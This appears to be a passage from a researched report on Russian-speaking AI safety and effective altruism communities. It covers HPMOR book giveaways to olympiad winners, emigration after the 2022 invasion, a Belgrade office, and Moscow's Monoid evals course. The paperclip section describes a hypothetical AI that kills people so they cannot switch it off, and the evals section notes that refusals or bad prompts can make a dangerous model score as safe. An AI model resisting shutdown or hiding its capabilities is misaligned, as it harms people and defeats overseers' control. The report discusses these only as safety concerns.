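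Delivery cost about $5 a set on average, so sending books to 1,500 winners cost around $7,500. If even one of them went into AI safety because of the books, the delivery would be cheap compared with the $13,000 the Long-Term Future Fund paid for six months of translation in 2022. Delivering the remaining 5,500 sets at the same price would cost $27,500. The crowdfunded money had run out by early 2025, and Samin and his colleagues had spent about 2.2 million roubles of their own on postage and on copies of Russell's and Ord's books.

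These sums leave out the time needed to write to the recipients, which is probably the largest cost, and nobody has put in that time. More books will not help much, because the project already has 1,500 addresses it is not using.

### The objections, and a different book project

A commenter on the EA Forum version of *No one has the ball on 1500 Russian olympiad winners* called the project a poor use of a $28,000 grant. They assumed that most recipients had either not read the novel or had read it for fun without noticing its message, and pointed out that it was free online. Samin replied that no EA money had gone into printing his books and that he had nothing to do with that grant.

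The grant was for a project by Mikhail Yagudin, who wanted to give HPMOR to winners at the 2019 European Girls' Mathematical Olympiad and the 2020 IMO. The Long-Term Future Fund recommended it in the same round as Kocherga's $50,000, but a private donor offered to pay before the Centre for Effective Altruism had decided whether to approve it, so the money did not come from the fund either. The plan was for roughly 650 copies at about $43 each, more than three times what Samin's sets cost to print and deliver. Samin says that the grant report also wrongly claimed the project was coordinated with his team, and that he was surprised to learn of it in 2019.

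One of the fund's managers explained at the time why mathematics olympiads seemed a better choice than other competitions. Students inspired by the books could go on to SPARC and ESPR, two summer programmes with a rationalist flavour, and would find other people from the olympiads already involved. That is a good argument for Yagudin's project. Samin's readers, by contrast, had a novel and perhaps a book by Russell, but mostly had to find the next step themselves.

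Samin's answer about who paid for the grant is correct, but it does not settle whether the plan was worthwhile, and two IMO medallists disagreed about that. One was glad that the money had not come from EA but still thought medallists were not an especially useful audience, and saw no value in giving the novel to potential alignment researchers. The other called the plan extremely reasonable, having entered AI safety partly because of reading HPMOR ten years earlier.

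A commenter on LessWrong objected for a different reason, saying that picking out "high-value targets" and getting them to help the EA community looked like a cult tactic. Samin said he wanted capable people to learn about what is probably the most important problem humanity has faced, and to be able to work on it if they decided to. The recipients had all asked for the books, and the announcement mentioned effective altruism openly. The complaint would be stronger if the planned emails had gone out, since some recipients were still at school and had signed up for a free novel.

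### Did the novel bring people into AI safety?

Samin's work has moved towards AI safety. In an older profile, he said he did outreach and translation, had income from a startup he owned, and was considering a switch to alignment research. He now runs two small non-profits, the AI Governance and Safety Institute and the AI Safety and Governance Fund. He has donated more than $100,000 to EA causes, including over $60,000 to MIRI.

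His recent LessWrong posts cover subjects from cryonics to learning absolute pitch, but several are about the risks from AI and the companies that build it. In October 2025 he announced a website meant to automatically convince visitors that AI could cause a catastrophe. The following month he argued at length that Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, is untrustworthy unless its governance changes. In June 2026 he released a tracker of the political action committees that spend money on AI policy in American elections. He describes his technical contribution as views on "very obvious shallow stuff", but adds that many researchers have told him that talking with him improved their understanding of alignment.

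In the January 2025 discussion, Samin wrote that nearly all the people of Russian origin in AI safety had come to the field through HPMOR, though he called his evidence anecdotal. An IOI gold medallist had contacted him days before, while working through ARENA, a course in technical alignment. He thinks the novel gives such people altruistic values and makes them act on those values, and that its content about AI matters much less.

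Samin is likely to hear a disproportionate number of such stories, because people who owe their interest to HPMOR have a reason to write to the man who printed it, while those who came through a university course or a colleague don't. He remarked that Russian teenagers who like mathematics and computing often like HPMOR too. If so, many future safety researchers would have read it whether or not it affected their careers. Some recipients had read it before they asked for a set.

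The closest thing to a proper count is LessWrong's 2013 reader survey, in which a quarter of the 1,636 respondents had found the site through HPMOR and many more had read it. The respondents were readers of an English-language forum and mostly not safety researchers, so the share among Russian speakers in the field could well be higher. There were also other routes, such as the interest in transhumanism that brought some people to the Moscow meetups Alexey Turchin helped organise.

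Even if Samin were right about the novel, that would be weak evidence about the effect of the parcels. The translation had been online for years before he began sending sets to olympiad winners in December 2022. Someone already working in AI safety by January 2025 had most likely read it online or in a set from the campaign.

Samin published some feedback from the recipients on 1 May 2026, in *What do Russian olympiad winners think of HPMOR* (2026). More than half of those who rated the books gave them 10 out of 10. He had given Claude access to the project's data and asked it to build a page presenting them, and he warned that the page might contain mistakes in details other than the data. His post does not include any other scores, the number of respondents or the wording of the questions.

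The rating shows that the commenter who assumed hardly anyone had read the books seriously was wrong, at least about the people who replied. But these people had asked for the books and chosen to rate them, and someone who gave up after three chapters is less likely to send a rating. The rating also doesn't show whether the books influenced anyone's career, since a reader can love a novel without changing careers.

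A fairer test of the claim about researchers would use a list of Russian speakers in AI safety that did not come from Samin's contacts. Someone would ask them how they first became interested in the field, without mentioning HPMOR, and then ask whether they had read it. They would ask the same questions of Russian-speaking machine learning researchers of similar age who work on other things. If four-fifths of both groups had read the novel, having read it would probably be a sign of the kind of person who enters either field. Samin's explanation would look much better if four-fifths of the safety researchers had read it but only a fifth of the others had.

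The effect of the parcels is harder to test. Samin could have sent books to a random half of the applicants at once and made the others wait a few years. But suppose one olympiad winner in 200 goes into AI safety without the books, and the books double that to one in 100. With 750 people in each half, he would expect seven or eight people to enter the field with books and about four without, and chance could easily produce a gap of that size. He would do better to count more common outcomes, such as taking a course in AI safety or answering an invitation to a call, though someone would first have to send the invitations.

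## Departure abroad and the groups active now, 2022 to 2026

Russia had almost no local EA groups left for olympiad winners to join when Mikhail Samin began sending them novels in December 2022. That winter he wrote that most of the organisers had left the country, the city groups no longer existed, and he knew of no university groups. By then, most Russian members talked to each other online, wherever they lived.

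### The spring of 2022

Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022. On 3 March, an anonymous member of the EA Forum (2022) wrote that anyone in Russia should probably leave as soon as possible. *Get Russians out of Russia*, a post from the same month, gave some reasons. Police had arrested more than 13,000 people over anti-war protests, and people could now go to prison for 15 years for spreading "false information" about the invasion. Prediction markets gave a 65 percent chance that Russia would close its borders that month, though it did not.

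Alexey Turchin, who had helped organise the first Moscow meetups, left for Bishkek in Kyrgyzstan with his family on 8 March. In *I left Russia on March 8*, Turchin (2022) described being questioned on the Russian side of the border about when he would return and why his holiday was so long. Some travellers said guards had read the messages on their phones. Many Kyrgyz citizens work in Russia, so planes were still flying and money transfers seemed to work. He planned to rent for a couple of months and look for a remote job. A member of the St Petersburg LessWrong community replied that they were also in Bishkek and would like to meet.

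Other people had trouble accessing their savings. According to *Let Russians go abroad*, an appeal on the EA Forum that March, a law of 2 March barred Russian residents from transferring money abroad and let travellers take no more than $10,000 in foreign cash out of the country. Anyone who had spent 183 days of the year in Russia counted as a resident, so the ban also affected people who had just left. A commenter added that rents in Yerevan had doubled or tripled. The following winter, Samin still assumed that people living in Russia could not donate to EA charities abroad.

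Sanctions stopped money going the other way. The same appeal mentioned a Russian machine learning researcher whose AI safety grant had been cancelled because of them. He wrote in the comments that the funder had also asked him to return the rest of the money. By 15 March it seemed he could keep the money, but he was still looking for a job.

Many people could not get visas either. In April a commenter called Alex Berezhnoy, almost certainly the EA Russia co-founder Sasha Berezhnoi, wrote that he had been waiting two months for a British visa to attend EA Global, the movement's main conference. Paying visa fees was also difficult, because Visa and Mastercard had stopped working in Russia.

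He was replying to Manuel Allgaier (2022), a German EA member who had asked in *Drain Putin's brains (help skilled Russians emigrate)* whether such help might end the war sooner. Berezhnoy wanted more visas for Russians but did not expect them to shorten the war. He put the IT sector at about 1 percent of Russia's GDP and thought Putin was happy to see likely protesters leave. Almost everyone who worked for the military was banned from travelling anyway. Allgaier accepted this the next day, though he still wanted to help Russians who disagreed with the war.

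Berezhnoi now runs EA Anywhere, an online group for people without a local one, and gives his location as New York. He does not say when he moved.

Samin thinks the Russian authorities would probably imprison him if he visited. He co-founded the Moscow branch of Vesna, a democratic movement, coordinated election observers in one district and helped the messaging service Telegram get around internet censorship. He also wrote appeals that won court cases against the government, and police detained him. Most members had no such record, so his risk is a poor guide to theirs.

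An anonymous LessWrong member posted *AI researchers from Russia looking for a new home*, asking for job openings and relocation help on behalf of researchers in fields such as language processing and computer vision. One reader offered remote work on a program that finds Lego bricks in pictures. Another advised people to leave first and make a long-term plan afterwards, and shared a list of resources that included a site collecting university places and internships for young researchers leaving Ukraine, Russia and Belarus. A third pointed out that anonymity protected the coordinator but made them harder to trust, and suggested asking the moderators to vouch for the account.

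The anonymous member also thought that relocating as many of these researchers as possible would be good for AI safety, but gave no argument. Relocation might help if the researchers then worked on safety or joined a more careful employer. But if a computer vision researcher does the same work in another country, the move mostly changes where the work is done.

### Ukrainian and Belarusian members

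On the evening of the invasion, Allgaier started the thread *What are effective ways to help Ukrainians right now* (2022). Nina, who organised the EA group in Kyiv, replied that assessing Ukrainian charities had been one of the group's priorities, but the war began before they got to it. The best she could recommend was donating to the government's accounts for the army and for medics. She also asked to speak to specialists in great-power conflict, because some of her members were still in Ukraine and wanted advice.

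Nina thought it was also important to support protesters, human rights activists and independent media in Russia. Berezhnoy had already recommended supporting the free press there, 80 minutes after Allgaier posted the question. A member in Poland was arranging transport from the border and was 97 percent confident of finding someone a temporary place to stay in a major Polish city, but only 30 percent confident of finding a long-term one.

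In *Help Ukraine*, Dmytro (2022), a LessWrong member in Kyiv, asked for donations, preferably to small organisations and those that equipped soldiers. He argued that a world without Putin would be safer for his readers too. The reception was mixed. One reader had already donated. Another supported Ukraine but thought the post was out of place on the site. A third found it hard to see how donations would lead to a world without Putin. That is a fair objection to one of his arguments, but he also said that a Ukrainian victory or some kind of peace would mean fewer deaths and fewer lost homes.

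Effective Altruism Kyiv stopped its social events because of the war, and the EA Forum lists it as inactive. *Wow cost of living in Ukraine is cheap*, an undated funding application by a main organiser of EA Ukraine, describes a small network with an introductory fellowship, social events and translations in progress. The organiser wrote that the network had too few members for more events to draw more people, and wanted steady support for it instead of rapid growth.

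Some forum reports about Belarus were second-hand. One participant in Allgaier's thread had relatives there who would say only "it's hard" when the family phoned. The participant was fairly sure that the relatives opposed the war and were afraid to say so. In the LessWrong post *(I didn't know how to name the post.)*, a young man in Russia who was worried about mobilisation wrote that he and his partner in Belarus could no longer meet.

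### Where the emigrants went

*The war-induced exodus from Russia* (Zavadskaya, 2023) estimates that about 800,000 Russians had left because of the invasion by March 2023. Kazakhstan, Georgia, Turkey and Armenia took in the most. Storyev (2023) estimated 820,000 to 920,000 for September 2023. Nobody seems to have counted the rationalists or EA members among them, so "most of the organisers" is about the most precise description available. Some of them may have preferred not to be counted. A commenter in Allgaier's thread had warned people not to name anyone who was leaving or still in Russia, because it could harm them and their families for years.

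In 2019, Oliver Habryka of the Long-Term Future Fund cared most about whether talented Russians could move to the English-speaking world. The war made many people move, but most went to countries they could enter without much paperwork, and few of those countries had organisations working on AI safety.

Meetup lists give only a rough idea of where readers of LessWrong and related blogs live now. Astral Codex Ten's *Meetups Everywhere Spring 2026* (2026) lists more than 180 cities, including Moscow, Tbilisi, Belgrade, Limassol in Cyprus and Kyiv. Yerevan and Almaty are missing, but that doesn't prove much, since a city appears only if somebody volunteers to hold a meetup there. None of the organisers in the five cities named above describes the group as Russian-speaking, although the one in Moscow wrote the address in Russian and the one in Kyiv linked to a group called LessWrong UA. The readers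 who meet in Tbilisi and Belgrade may therefore be locals, emigrants from Russia or both.

### An office in Belgrade

The evidence is better for Belgrade, where AI Safety Hub Serbia opened an office for AI safety researchers in 2023. It gave priority to citizens of countries such as Russia and China. It charged €150 a month for a place, about half the usual price in the city, and offered subsidies to people who needed them.

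Russians could enter Serbia for 30 days without a visa. Dušan Nešić, who managed the project, explained that they could re-enter any number of times, so someone who crossed into Bosnia and back once a month could stay indefinitely. He knew people who had done this for about seven years. Russians could instead register a company and get a residence permit. Meduza's *Dispatch from Belgrade* (2024) describes Russians in Serbia using both methods.

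Belgrade AI Safety's *AI Safety Serbia Hub Office Space for Frugal AI Safety Researchers*, a later funding appeal under the project's new name, put a border trip at €25 and three hours, or €300 and 36 hours a year for monthly trips. A company cost about €500 to set up and €300 a month in tax, or €4,100 in the first year. It gave the owner residency, health insurance and a chance of citizenship after three to five years, but a researcher with little money would probably take the bus to Bosnia each month instead.

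AI Safety Hub Serbia had advertised "visa-free work privileges", and a commenter asked where Serbia's visa rules mentioned work. Nešić replied that repeated entries allowed people to live in Serbia, work from there and have a bank account. His answer explained how they could stay, but he cited no rule that allowed them to work after entering as visitors.

The office had three rooms and space for 8 to 15 people. It cost about €550 a month, which four tenants paying full price would have covered. After several months it had one full-time user and one new researcher, which Nešić called "underwhelming". At one point the rent money ran out and he paid the difference himself. Visitors included British and Russian citizens who needed to spend time outside the EU because of visa limits. One researcher who worked there for about two months later joined a fellowship at PIBBSS, an AI safety research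 organisation. According to Manifund's *Long-Term Future Fund* listing, the project raised a total of $10,500, enough for about a year and a half of rent but not for a salary.

Nešić thought that if the office had existed in 2022, Russian and Ukrainian researchers could have gathered there while they looked for somewhere permanent. That seems plausible, but it opened more than a year after the first departures, when many of those people must have found somewhere else. He wanted to keep it partly in case of another crisis. At €550 a month that is cheap, though a funder would have to believe that the next group of researchers would hear about the office and choose Belgrade.

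### Telegram and the paperclip minimisers

The Russian-speaking EA community now operates online, with participants in many countries. It has a Telegram channel and chat, a Discord server and the Russian edition of the 80,000 Hours career guide. Members can join from where they live and stay involved when they move, but an online group can't provide a place to work and makes casual meetings with newcomers less likely.

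People interested in AI safety also have a Telegram chat called *Минимизаторы скрепок*, "Paperclip Minimisers". The name reverses a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which someone gives a very capable AI the goal of making as many paperclips as possible. The AI kills people without malice, because they might switch it off and because it could use their atoms for paperclips.

An online conference was planned for 10 and 11 January 2025, with the link available in the chat. Members of two groups were due to present their first AI safety projects. One was a reading group on agent foundations, the theoretical study of what it means for a system to have goals and make decisions. The other, Runway, helped people build the skills they needed to enter the field. Experts were also due to describe current research and explain how to begin.

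The Telegram channel that announced the conference also carried its author's complaint that most researchers work on tractable problems and neglect the fundamental ones. The author's team had one of the 32 projects at the tenth AI Safety Camp, a three-month online research programme that began in January 2025. The team was also taking part in an international hackathon on evals, which are tests of what an AI model can do and how it behaves.

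The author also reposted an analysis of grants by Open Philanthropy, then the largest funder of AI safety. By this count, 68 percent of its $28 million for technical AI safety in 2024 went to evals and benchmarks, and its funding for other technical safety work had fallen by about 80 percent since 2022. Someone in Moscow who wanted a job in the field therefore had a practical reason to learn evals, even if they agreed with the author about the fundamental problems.

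### Monoid

Monoid AI Safety Hub is the main place in Moscow to learn about AI safety in person. Its page on LessWrong lists study groups, technical courses, workshops and meetups. Its chief executive, who posts as meriton, also does independent research on conceptual questions in AI safety.

Monoid continues some of the social life that Kocherga provided. In December 2025 it held a secular winter solstice, a holiday that rationalists in several countries celebrate. Monoid's *Moscow Secular Winter Solstice 2025* (2025) gives the theme as human values, which a good AI should be aligned with, and raises the question of whether anything can be good for everyone. The Astral Codex Ten meetup on 4 April 2026 was also at Monoid. Monoid's programme is narrower than Kocherga's because it is organised around AI safety.

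By early 2026 Monoid AI Safety Hub had run six courses and was recruiting for a seventh, its first to focus on evals. Its *Announcement* describes a free course in Russian, running from 14 March to 21 June, online or in Moscow. Monoid expected to enrol 100 to 150 people. A similar number took Kocherga's two-day workshop in its first three years, but Monoid's figure was a forecast, and people easily drop out of free courses.

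The course had five weeks of study and five of project work. Its dates cover 14 weeks, which presumably left time for a break and late projects. In the study phase, participants worked in Colab notebooks, which are web pages that can run code. They mostly used Inspect, free software from the UK AI Security Institute. An eval in Inspect combines a set of tasks with a solver, which controls how the model attempts them, and a scorer, which marks the results. Participants also took quizzes and kept a research journal explaining the choices they had made in their notebooks.

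Monoid included the journal because an eval can run without errors and still mislead. Suppose a model fails 80 of 100 tasks that involve breaking into a test computer. It may lack the skill, but the prompt may have been bad, or the model may have refused to carry out an attack. Someone who reports only the score of 20 percent could declare a dangerous model safe. Rewriting the prompt and reading the model's answers would help tell these cases apart. Monoid wanted to give such questions the same weight as the programming, and was partly inspired by "We Need a Science of Evals", a post by Marius Hobbhahn and Jérémy Scheurer that calls for more rigorous methods.

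In the second phase, participants worked under mentors who were engineers or researchers in evals or related areas. They could take a project from a mentor or choose one from a list of more than 100 open problems. Finding enough mentors may have been the hardest part, since even in teams of four, 100 to 150 people would need 25 to 38 projects. Monoid wanted the projects to be useful to others as well as good practice, so the best measure of the course would be how many projects other researchers later used.

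Monoid thanked six people for helping with the curriculum, the notebooks and the quiz platform, but did not mention a funder. Participants don't pay, so someone else has to pay for the rooms and staff. Kocherga's losses suggest that this funding is important.

### Working on AI safety from Russia

Russian universities teach some of the same skills, mostly as part of AI security. AI security protects a system from attackers, while AI safety also covers harm the system might do when no one is attacking it. ITMO University's *What’s wrong with information security in AI?* describes a laboratory the university set up with the company Raft to train specialists in language model security. HSE University's *HSE MIEM and Ozon Launch Joint Workshop on AI Systems Security* announces similar training with Ozon, the online retailer.

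The two subjects overlap in *Безопасность систем на базе LLM* ("Security of LLM-based systems"), a 40-hour course for fourth-year students at HSE University (the Higher School of Economics) in 2025/26. Most of the eight units cover attacks and defences, but one covers "Technical AI Safety" and mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what a model is computing internally. Students also learn about sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into parts that people may be able to interpret. Homework on interpretability counts for 20 percent of the grade. Students could learn a useful research skill from the course but get only a brief introduction to why the rationalists worry about AI.

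People can discuss that worry in Russia. At a 2025 seminar held by the PIR Center, a Russian think tank, a speaker named superintelligence as the most serious concern because people might lose control of it or it might misinterpret the goals they gave it (*Artificial Intelligence in the Context of International Security*, 2025). The speaker also described a debate between "doomers", optimists and a group in between. The wartime censorship laws target other subjects, and a class on evals need not mention the war. But the laws still affect everyone who teaches or attends the class, and they are a reason to leave Russia unrelated to AI.

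Someone in Russia can therefore still learn the field, contribute to open-source software, test models whose weights are free to download, and teach other people, but getting paid for this work is harder. Visa and Mastercard have withdrawn from Russia, which makes it awkward even to buy access to a foreign company's model. The grant cancelled in 2022 shows the risk of depending on a foreign funder. Difficulty getting travel visas also keeps people away from the conferences where researchers meet employers.

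People who stay in Russia might also help to keep it from starting an AI arms race, as Samin hoped. To have much chance of that, they would have to work at Russian companies or advise Russian officials, which is hard to do from Belgrade or New York. They would probably still fail, since junior engineers rarely decide national policy. For most graduates of Monoid's courses, the more immediate problem is finding an employer abroad who can hire them remotely or get them a visa.
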